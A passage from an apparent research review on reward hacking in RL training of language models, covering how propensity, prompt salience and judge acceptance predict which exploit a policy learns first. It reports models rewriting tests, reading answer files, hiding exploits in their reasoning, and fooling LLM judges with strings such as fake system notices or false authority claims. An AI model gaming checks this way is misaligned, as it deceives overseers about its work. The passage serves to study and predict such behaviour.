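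Evolution strategies moved the weights much farther from the starting model than GRPO did, so staying closer to the starting weights is not the explanation. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with about four billion weights on Countdown. Evolution strategies moved the weights a distance of 87.3 and GRPO moved them 1.0, with similar accuracy. Most of the movement under evolution strategies is a random walk, for which Hoy and colleagues derive a typical distance of α√(dT/N) for d weights and T iterations. This gives about 87 for their settings. Ba and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did.

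Drift in the outputs is a more plausible explanation, because most of the random movement in the weights has little effect on the outputs. But the amount of drift does not neatly separate the settings with the exploit from those without it. In the conciseness experiment, evolution strategies with σ = 0.001 had by far the lowest KL divergence, but with σ = 0.0015 the divergence was 0.813, close to the 0.861 of the GRPO runs that had no KL penalty and avoided the exploit. GRPO with a KL weight of 0.0167 had a divergence of 1.591 and did not produce nonsense either. Evolution strategies also do not always change outputs less than GRPO does. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics changed the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats under evolution strategies and 0.01 under GRPO.

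The direction in which weights drift may matter more than how far they drift. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the weight updates in runs that exploited the reward turned sharply away from the directions in which a few steps of clean supervised training had moved the weights. Anchoring the updates to those directions substantially delayed the exploits. However, moving in unrelated directions cannot be enough to cause an exploit, since evolution strategies routinely do this.

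The size of the training steps could also explain the result. Qiu and colleagues tried GRPO with four learning rates, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. At the two lowest, rewards stayed close to those of the starting model. GRPO achieved an average reward above 0.85 only with the highest learning rate and a KL weight of 0 or 0.01, the same combinations that led to nonsense. It may have found the exploit because it was optimizing the reward more aggressively. For evolution strategies, the learning rate was always half of σ, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of larger steps from that of wider noise.

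GRPO results also depend heavily on the implementation. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Countdown and reached 37.6% accuracy with GRPO and 15.2% with evolution strategies. Qiu and colleagues had reported 16.8% for evolution strategies on the same task and model, but at most 14.9% for any of their reinforcement learning methods. The two groups' GRPO results differ far more than their evolution strategies results, so a different implementation of GRPO might also change how often the model produces nonsense.

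### The same exploits under different kinds of search

The conciseness experiment therefore does not establish that poor neighbours kept evolution strategies away from the exploit. But the two-exploit example shows that the search method can decide whether local volume predicts the outcome. In the version of the example where A's logit is ten times as sensitive to its weight, A has the larger local volume but B is more common at the start:

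| Search method | Exploit A | Exploit B | Takes off first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, T = 1 | Wait of about 9,850 | Wait of about 1,000 | B |
| Policy gradient, T = 2 | Wait of about 40 | Wait of about 150 | A |
| Evolution strategies, noise of 5 | 39% of copies use it | 8% of copies use it | A |

The starting weights, the rewards and the regions where each exploit is the most likely output are the same in every row. Local volume predicts the order under evolution strategies because the noisy copies sample it directly. Under policy-gradient training, it mispredicts the order at T = 1, but raising the temperature to 2 reduces B's lead in probability from a factor of about 1,000 to about 30, which A's greater sensitivity can overcome.

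## What the pretrained model already tends to do

The starting probabilities in the two-exploit example were assumptions. A real language model gets its starting probabilities from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and from any supervised fine-tuning that follows.

Training a network from scratch usually starts each run from new random weights, so a larger region of parameter space is more likely to contain or lie near a starting point. Reinforcement learning on a language model starts every run from the same pretrained weights, so a region's size does little to help training reach it if it is far from those weights.

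Runs also tend to stay close to their starting weights. According to *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero left 86% of the base model's weights unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, at least in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. That format keeps only two or three significant digits, so some of the weights counted as unchanged may have moved by amounts too small to register.

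Within this small area, training mostly changes how often the model does things it could already do. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, describes the process with a simple formula. If the starting model uses strategy j with probability w₀(j), and the strategy earns an average reward of f(j), then after training for a time τ its probability is

w(j) ∝ w₀(j) · exp(τ · f(j))

A strategy with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Two strategies with the same average reward keep their starting ratio, so if exploit B begins 1,000 times as common as exploit A, it stays that way however long training lasts. The free energy formula of Elliott and colleagues gives a very different result for two exploits with equal rewards, because in that formula the ratio depends on their volumes.

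Liu's formula is exact for natural policy gradient, a method that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. It also assumes that every update uses each strategy's true average reward, without sampling noise. With ordinary policy gradient, the more common of two equally rewarded exploits becomes even more common relative to the other, because its logit rises faster.

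### Sampling the base model many times

If reinforcement learning mostly reweights existing outputs, a trained model should solve only problems that the base model already solves occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

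pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem with p = 0.01 therefore has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%.

Yue and colleagues compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming or visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models solved more when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem and only one had to succeed. With 128 attempts, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points on one mathematics benchmark. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, its success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256.

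Both changes can happen together. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1%, which gives an average pass@1 of 15.5% and a pass@256 of 96%. If training changes these rates to 90% and zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 drops to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that this kind of training helps when the model's most common answer is correct, and hurts when a correct answer appears but isn't the most common.

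Correct final answers can come from lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of them. Of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one answer with valid reasoning. For two competition problems, they also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. These answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write, though two problems are a very small sample.

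By contrast, a model given supervised training on a stronger model's answers beat its base model at every k, which suggests that it had learned something new. A policy trained only on its own rollouts has no such outside source of answers.

Pass@256 misses many of the exploits that training can find. An exploit with a propensity of 10⁻³ has a 77% chance of not appearing in 256 samples, yet it should appear dozens of times in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs. Yue and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 but trained at a temperature of 1, so training could sample rare outputs that the test settings would have made rarer or removed.

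One of their results does not fit the one-logit model, in which a KL penalty helps preserve rare outputs. Adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.001) left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128.

### Problems just beyond the base model

The later paper *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what its base model can do. It argues that pass@256 falls mostly because of too much training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight sampled answers to a problem is correct, the model's chance of success on each attempt is probably around 1/8, and its pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but can still make the model's answers less varied.

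A seven-billion-weight model was trained on mathematics for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

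Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. GRPO would have provided no training signal on these problems, but they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which shifted probability from that answer to all others. An exploit could become more probable in the same way before the policy had ever sampled it.

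Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found evidence for both sides of the debate over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. They pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning did not improve pass@128 on problems of this length. When they applied it to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only sometimes, pass@128 on longer problems rose by up to 42 percentage points. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the current consensus is similarly that reinforcement learning may produce new behaviour near the edge of what the base model can do.

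Zhang and colleagues also varied how often a particular kind of story problem appeared in pretraining. Later reinforcement learning taught the model to solve such problems, even ones with 20 operations, when simple examples made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0% or 0.1%.

A few examples can also help after pretraining. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions, and then applied GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 percentage points above the base models' average, compared with 0.5 points below it for GRPO alone.

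Liu proves that, under certain conditions, no update can raise pass@1 without pass@k eventually falling below the base model's as k increases. But the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, all of which the base model already uses, so it can't show whether training creates new ones.

### A few exploit examples in the fine-tuning data

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) showed that a few examples can have the same effect on an exploit. Their task gives the model some numbers and asks for an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file that contains its solution and the file that tests it. Apart from a small part for correct formatting, the training reward depends on whether the test passes, so a model can earn it by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check, not used in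 training, shows whether the expression is correct.

Khalifa and colleagues began by training eight models with GRPO, without first fine-tuning them on the task. Only two learned to exploit the test, while the others got better at the puzzle. Next, they fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including about 190 (1.2%) in which o4-mini had cheated.

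After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never used exploits, but several began to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned any exploit without the fine-tuning, ended up exploiting the test in more than 96% of its answers. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training, its exploit rate stayed near zero, so the cheating examples were responsible rather than fine-tuning in general.

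An exploit rate that looks like zero on a graph can be high enough for training to reinforce the exploit. At a rate of 0.5% and 256 rollouts per step, the policy would produce an average of about 1.3 exploits per step.

In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. A higher share generally made the exploit rate start rising sharply earlier. Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploit rate of about 80% in all three cases, so the share affected only how long this took. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and at around 50% with the other two.

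Fine-tuning also seems to have influenced which exploit the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without any examples, always changed the target. These are different models, so the examples may not explain the whole difference. Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even though it received the same fine-tuning as the larger Qwen models, so examples were not always enough to make a model cheat.

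The cheating examples changed the starting point for reinforcement learning but not the puzzles, the tests or the network's architecture, so the exploit's total volume can't explain why it became common only with them. Local volume could still provide a geometric explanation, because fine-tuning may have moved the weights to a place with more exploiting models nearby.

### How densely solutions surround a pretrained model

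Pretraining does affect which models lie nearby. Gan and Isola measured this with what they call solution density:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here θ are the pretrained weights, ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every weight, and s is the model's score on a task. If s is accuracy and m is five percentage points, δ(m) is the share of noisy copies that score at least five points higher than the original.

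With σ at 0.005, density rose with each increase in size among the Qwen2.5 models tested, for several values of m. Without pretraining, random search failed at every size tested.

In a small experiment that suggests why, Gan and Isola trained networks to continue simple curves, then added noise to the weights. When a network had been trained on many kinds of curve, its noisy copies continued a new curve in many different ways, some of them right. The noisy copies of a network trained only on straight lines all behaved much alike, and noise had almost no effect on an untrained network. Varied pretraining data therefore seem to let small random changes to the weights produce varied behaviours.

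Noise with σ = 0.005 moves the weights a long way, however. The distance is typically σ√d, where d is the number of weights. For a model with four billion weights, that is about 316, whereas GRPO moved a model of that size by only 1.0 in Hoy and colleagues' experiment. The two distances are not directly comparable, because most of a random movement has little effect on the outputs. Still, solution density describes models much farther from the pretrained model than those GRPO reaches.

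Gan and Isola also turned random noise into a training method, RandOpt. It creates up to several thousand noisy copies of the model, keeps the K that score best on a set of examples, and combines their answers to each new question by vote. With K = 50, RandOpt mostly matched or beat GRPO and other methods given the same training compute. But the GRPO models in this comparison answered each question only once. Voting improved them too, and RandOpt was much weaker with a single copy.

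Some of the gains also had little to do with better reasoning. On school mathematics problems, RandOpt raised one model's accuracy by 19.0 percentage points by correcting the format of its answers and by 12.3 points by correcting the answers themselves.

Dufour and colleagues found that ordinary sampling could produce much of the gain that comes from voting among copies of a model with random noise added to their weights. On the Countdown puzzle, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% when it always chose the most likely token. Voting among noisy copies raised this to 91.7%, and voting among answers sampled from the unchanged model raised it to 92.1%. On harder mathematics problems, the noisy copies did better, scoring 80.7% against 77.7%. Some of the variety that random weight changes reveal therefore already appears when the original model is sampled.

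### Wider regions and successful searches

If local volume determines what random search finds, behaviours with wider regions should be easier to find. Gröger, Wen and Brbić tested this in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They taught 18 models nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular style or repeating the input, by learning one vector per layer to add to the model's activations while leaving the weights unchanged. They then rescaled and rotated this set of vectors and recorded how much they could change it before half of the gain disappeared. They counted a behaviour as having a wider region if it survived larger changes.

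They then searched for the same behaviours with 300 random changes to the weights. The search found at least one behaviour in eight of the models, giving 72 model-behaviour pairs. Across these pairs, the width of the region and the success of the search had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1. The search never succeeded in the narrowest quarter of regions and succeeded in 17% of the widest quarter.

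This is moderate evidence that width matters for random search in the weights, but Gröger and colleagues measured width in the model's activations, not its weights. Wider regions also tended to belong to behaviours that the model performed more reliably after the change (correlation 0.64), so width may partly reflect how readily a model performs a behaviour.

None of these experiments measured reward exploits. Gan and Isola studied skills such as arithmetic, programming and chemistry, and Gröger and colleagues studied styles and simple rules. Dufour and colleagues came closest to finding an exploit when they repeated the random search on a task that involves classifying chemical reactions. A small model's accuracy rose to 24.9%, largely because the selected copies answered with the most common type 76% of the time. Random search can evidently find a shortcut, but we can't tell from one example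 how common such shortcuts are in the parameter space around a pretrained model.

### Why propensity and density are hard to tell apart

Suppose researchers measured each exploit's density around a pretrained model as the share of noisy copies of the model that regularly use it. If training reached the densest exploits most often, that would not show that density was the cause. The pretrained model's existing tendency to use an exploit could make that exploit both denser and easier for training to find.

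When the noise is small and the exploits' logits are equally sensitive to the weights, density and propensity rank the exploits in the same order, because both then depend on the starting logit. Density would therefore predict reachability as well as propensity does, even though GRPO doesn't change the weights at random.

Countdown-Code has the same ambiguity. Fine-tuning on cheating examples presumably made the model more likely to cheat, but it may also have raised the density of cheating models near it in parameter space. Khalifa and colleagues measured only how often the models cheated.

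The two quantities can differ when an exploit has many forms. For example, a judge might accept any of 20 empty openers, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". If the policy writes each of them 1% of the time and makes an honest attempt the other 80%, its propensity for the exploit is 20%. An exploit with only one form, which the policy writes 20% of the time, has the same propensity.

| | One form | Twenty forms |
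|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 20% | 20% |
| Groups of eight that contain the exploit | 83% | 83% |
| Noisy copies in which a form of the exploit is the most likely output | 8.3% | at most 0.012% |

The last row assumes that noise shifts the gap between each form's logit and the honest attempt's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. A single form at 20% is only 1.4 below the honest attempt, but each of the 20 forms is 4.4 below it, and noise rarely closes a gap that large. A search through 1,000 noisy copies that always choose the most likely output would probably never find the exploit with 20 forms, but GRPO would sample it in most groups from the first step.

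## How noticeable an exploit is to the model

How likely a pretrained model is to try an exploit depends on the prompt as well as the weights. In π(y | x; θ), changing the prompt x can change the probability of an output y as much as changing the weights θ can. Adding one sentence to the prompt can make a policy that almost never tries an exploit try it every time.

### Salience as an effect of context

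Salience is how strongly the prompt or environment raises the chance that a policy with given weights tries an exploit. To measure it, one can keep the weights fixed, add a cue to the context, and record the change in log odds:

salience = log odds of trying the exploit with the cue − log odds without it

If a cue raises the chance of the exploit from 0.1% to 10%, its salience is about 4.7. A cue that makes the exploit less likely has negative salience.

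Salience is easier to tell apart from related quantities if we split exposure into three factors:

exposure = P(tries it) × P(carries it out, if tried) × P(judge rewards it)

Salience affects the first factor, and the second measures how easy the exploit is to carry out. Propensity is the product of the two factors, averaged over the contexts that occur in training, so it already includes salience. Reward size is separate from all three factors because it matters only after a rollout has earned the reward.

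A policy's average propensity to exploit can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose a tenth of the prompts contain a cue, and the policy exploits 5% of the time on those prompts and 0.01% of the time on the rest. Its propensity is then about 0.5%, and 98% of its exploits come from the prompts with the cue.

### A hint, an error message and an instruction

The simplest cue is a hint in the prompt. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave language models text games to play and access to a simulated file system. In one experiment on the word-guessing game Wordle, a file contained the secret word, and reading it counted as an exploit. When the prompt gave the file's location, two of the five models read it in all 30 trials. When the file was in the same directory but the prompt didn't mention it, neither model ever did. Finding it took only one extra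 command, so the difference was probably due to salience and not to difficulty. (Zero in 30 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.)

Other hints change both factors. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes training on mathematics problems whose prompts gave away the answer. Writing the answer as "3x3+3" instead of "12" made the model slower to learn the exploit. The expression is harder to recognize as the answer, but it also takes an extra step to use.

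An error message has a similar double effect if it reveals the path of a file that contains a test's expected outputs. A policy that sees the message is more likely to try reading the file, and also more likely to succeed, because it no longer has to guess the path. To isolate salience, one could compare this with a context that gives the same path in an ordinary list of project files. The message also appears only after the policy's code fails the test, so a policy will see it more often on hard problems. Difficulty could therefore encourage exploits even if the weights stay the same. Roth and colleagues found that most models exploited the games more often as the games became harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six.

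An instruction to look for loopholes may make the policy search for an exploit and treat using it as permitted, even if the instruction doesn't identify a particular one. Salience, as defined here, includes both effects because it measures the policy's behavior, not the reasons for it.

Instructions can also steer a model away from an exploit. Roth and colleagues found that forbidding exploits made all five models use them less but did not eliminate them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found the same during reinforcement learning. When their prompts described three ways to fool a code checker but prohibited using them, the exploits appeared later and less often, but still occurred. In a separate set of runs, the prompt didn't mention the exploits, but earlier training on synthetic documents had taught the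 models how the checker worked. All four models still learned to exploit it, so knowledge in the weights can substitute for a cue in the prompt.

### Hints that Qwen models rarely used

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed checker, and a secure checker showed whether the code really solved the problem. Some exploits were trivial, such as putting a particular string in a comment. In a harder one, the submitted code had to alter the inputs from which the checker would later compute the expected outputs. Every problem description contained a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

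The group then applied reinforcement learning to Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion weights. It tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixes of exploits and different training settings. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits. In one run the number of apparent exploits rose slowly, but some of these were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed checkers missed. The prompt contained the hints with or without the instruction, so having the necessary information there was not enough to make an exploit noticeable to the models.

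EleutherAI next used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

So the two models seem about equally able to carry out the new exploits but differ in how often they try. If the instruction made them try every time and did not affect how often their attempts succeeded, GPT-OSS tried about 70% of the time without it and Qwen less than 15%. EleutherAI speculates that this difference is related to Qwen's slow progress in reinforcement learning. The study did not include reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS, which would have tested this.

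But Qwen 3 models don't always need such an instruction. In *Steering RL Training*, the prompt said only that a function called run_tests() would evaluate Qwen3-4B's code, not that the model could replace this function with its own version. Before training, the model tried to replace it in 0.09% of its answers, or about once in every four batches of 256, yet it learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps in every ordinary run. One possible reason for the difference is that this exploit worked on every problem, whereas each of EleutherAI's 26 types worked on only about 29 problems on average. A policy that doesn't generalize from one exploit to another would then get far fewer chances to learn each of EleutherAI's types.

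### Repeated exploits in a single context

A policy can also create its own cues. Roth and colleagues had three models each complete 20 runs of ten consecutive Wordle games, with the earlier games in a run still in context. The first exploit often came only after several games, but once a model had used an exploit, it almost always did so again. The models were not trained during the runs, so their weights never changed.

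Roth and colleagues regard the repetition as evidence that the exploits were deliberate. But after the first exploit, the context contains the file's location and a record of using it successfully. This makes the exploit more noticeable and easier to carry out, so repetition alone isn't enough to determine what led to the first one.

This matters for measuring propensity. Suppose a policy has a 5% chance of discovering an exploit in any game and always repeats it afterwards. Ten games would contain 0.5 exploits on average if each started with an empty context, and about 2.4 if they shared one. Testing the policy on single games would therefore underestimate, by a factor of almost five, how often training on ten-game episodes could reward the exploit.

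Exploits can also spread between separate prompts during training, but this happens through changes to the model's weights. *SimHack* (2026) estimates how much reinforcing an exploit on one coding problem raises the model's tendency to use exploits on others. It ranks the problems by this effect to identify those most likely to lead to exploits on other problems.

### How quickly training finds an injected bias

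*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies when exploits begin by adding known biases to a judge. One language model scored the quality of each answer, and another added 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature, which was a set of specific words, a blessing phrase, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on general instructions and on health questions, with one run for each combination of feature and dataset.

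They dated the start of an exploit to the step at which the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The table's odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good ones.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Exploit begins at step | Odds ratio |
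|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrase | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| General instructions | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| General instructions | Particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| General instructions | Blessing phrase | Never | – |
| Health questions | Particular format | Never | – |

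The blessing phrases show the effect of context most clearly. The starting weights and the bonus were the same on both datasets, but the exploit began at step 68 on the health questions and never appeared on the general instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that such phrases were too rare in answers to general instructions. If so, the health questions made the phrases more salient without mentioning the bonus. The rest of the reward also differed between the datasets, so salience may not be the only cause.

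The odds ratios suggest how a policy can pick up an exploit without detecting the bias. If a feature tends to occur in good answers, training for quality makes it more common, which gives the bonus more chances to reinforce it. Features with low odds ratios did take longer to become exploits, although this pattern comes from only six runs.

The experiment also distinguishes how early the model discovers an exploit from how easily it can carry one out. When Wang and colleagues directly asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it succeeded 95% of the time with self-praise but only 66% with the format. Yet on general instructions the format exploit began 177 steps earlier. The difficulty showed up after the exploit had begun, when the format spread much more slowly than the other features.

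On health questions, raising the bonus for specific words from 0.3 to 1.0 made the exploit start at step 70 instead of step 133. The prompts and starting weights were the same, so the earlier start was due to the larger bonus and not to salience.

### Accidental and deliberate exploits

A model may use an exploit before its reasoning shows any sign that it has noticed the exploit. In a follow-up study, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits and tested successive checkpoints on exploit types not included in the examples. It searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, the reasoning contained none of these words for 62.5% of the 56 exploits examined. By checkpoint 44, this had dropped to 16.7% of 192. Most early exploits looked like accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that the checker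 wrongly accepted.

Some exploits are easy to commit by accident. If a checker passes any test that exceeds a time limit, a program that runs too slowly will pass. A hint can also lead a model to accidentally commit an exploit that seems to require a plan. For example, one of EleutherAI's checkers skipped all tests if the code contained a certain string, which a model might copy from the problem description into a comment.

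However, a model whose reasoning contains no telltale words may still have exploited the reward deliberately. When Hu and colleagues examined exploits by models trained with reinforcement learning, the reasoning concealed or disguised the exploit in about 30% of cases for two Qwen models and nearly 100% for a Llama and a Gemma model.

EleutherAI mainly aimed to estimate the probability of exploits too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. It used importance sampling, with the same kind of weighting as in Elliott and colleagues' estimate of regret. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned to write exploits, wrote the first words of a line of reasoning, and the model under study continued from there. EleutherAI then weighted each successful exploit by the probability that the model under study would write that opening, divided by the probability that the second copy would. The table compares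 these estimates with the rates EleutherAI measured by sampling the model normally.

| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by roughly two to five orders of magnitude. EleutherAI says this happened because its openings steered the model toward deliberate exploits, while most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning.

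Accidental exploits alone cannot explain an error this large. If 62.5% of exploits were accidental and the method missed all of them, the estimate would be only 2.7 times too low. The openings must also have missed most of the ways the model reached exploits that it did mention. When a telltale word appeared at checkpoint 15, it typically came about three quarters of the way through the reasoning, whereas the openings introduced the idea at the start.

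The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Over the first three checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated the exploit types whose rate later passed 10% from those whose rate did not, and over the first two it separated them well but not perfectly. But most of the negative cases came from models that had not been trained on exploits, which made separating the types much easier than predicting the outcome of a real training run.

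This study used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to exploit whether or not it ever does so by chance. Accidental exploits could matter more in reinforcement learning, because GRPO gives them the same advantage as deliberate ones. Training could therefore start to reinforce an exploit the model found by accident, and the model might reason about it explicitly only later.

### Which prompts a volume refers to

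Salience complicates any claim about an exploit's volume, because the same weights can exploit the tests under one prompt and not under another. One method Khalifa and colleagues tested for preventing exploits in Countdown-Code was to tell the model to exploit the tests during training, then remove this instruction afterwards. This almost eliminated the exploits, although the weights were the same with and without the instruction. Those weights are inside the exploit's region of parameter space if we define the region using prompts with the instruction, and outside it if we use prompts without it.

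A cue can even reverse which of two exploits has the larger volume. In the two-exploit example, suppose an extra sentence in the prompt raises A's starting logit by 8, from −13.8 to −5.8, and leaves B's at −6.9. With a normal distribution of standard deviation 5 around the starting weights, the probabilities and local volumes are then:

| | Exploit A | Exploit B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the sentence | about 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻³ |
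| Local volume without the sentence | 0.003 | 0.084 |
| Probability with the sentence | about 3 × 10⁻³ | about 10⁻³ |
| Local volume with the sentence | 0.12 | 0.084 |

Researchers who measured the volumes without the sentence would expect B to take off first, but if the training prompts contained it, A would.

Anyone reporting a volume therefore has to specify the inputs on which they measured it. This is possible in principle, since Elliott and colleagues average regret over the situations that occur in training, and Scherlis and Belrose average KL divergence over a chosen set of inputs. If the inputs match the training prompts, the volume reflects salience, as propensity does.

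Matching the prompts is harder when the policy's own actions add to the context. In the ten-game example, the policy exploits 5% of games that start with an empty context but every game that follows an exploit. The same weights are outside the exploit's region for games with an empty context and inside it for games that follow an exploit. How often each kind of game occurs depends on the policy's earlier actions, so a list of starting prompts does not fully specify the inputs.

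## Predicting which loophole is exploited first

Before training begins, researchers can measure how often a policy produces an exploit and how often the judge accepts it, without measuring volume. If sampling determines which exploits a policy finds, these two rates should be enough to predict which exploit it will adopt first. Lyu and colleagues came closest so far to testing such a prediction, made without geometry, using existing flaws in real judges.

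### Fourteen exploits and seven judges

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with about 1.5 billion weights, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge's verdict was the only reward. They used a separate rule, which did not affect training, to identify which of the accepted answers were wrong.

They studied 14 exploits: 13 from Huang and colleagues' collection, and the opener "Thought process:". Most were short fixed strings, such as "{", "True" or a fake system notice. An answer counted as an exploit only if the string dominated it, so answers with a boxed result or real mathematical work never counted.

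Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 samples were exploits, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded only about one every 36 training steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the model's propensity for each exploit by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter of them replaced by exploit strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers trained three versions of the model and rotated the shares, so that every exploit had each share once, regardless of how readily the judges accepted it.

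They then submitted each string to each judge as the answer to 471 problems. Since the strings are always wrong, the share that a judge accepted is its false-positive rate for that exploit. To measure propensity, they sampled 4,000 answers from each version of the policy at each level of difficulty. A training step used 256 rollouts, so the exposure per step is

256 × propensity × acceptance rate

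The 36 main runs each lasted 300 GRPO steps. In 24 of them, each of the three policies trained against each of four judges, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. The original model had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. Nine more runs, using only hard problems, tested whether the predictions held for three other judges. The last three runs were controls with no exploit strings in the fine-tuning data.

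### Two exploits with opposite strengths

In six further runs, the fine-tuning data contained only two exploits, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that the policy wrote one exploit more often but the judge accepted the other more often.

One pair consisted of two false assurances. The authority claim was "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The proof claim began "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems". In one run, the policy started with a propensity of 2.13% for the authority claim, which the judge accepted 61% of the time. Its exposure was therefore

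256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3

rewarded answers per step. The judge accepted the proof claim 90% of the time, but the policy wrote it in only 0.59% of its answers, for an exposure of about 1.4. The authority claim should therefore come first, although the judge is less likely to accept it. It did, at step 60.

The table shows this run and one run with each of the other two pairs.

| Pair | Exploit | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure per step | Exploitation begins |
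|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authority claim | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| 1 | Proof claim | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| 2 | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| 3 | Proof claim | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

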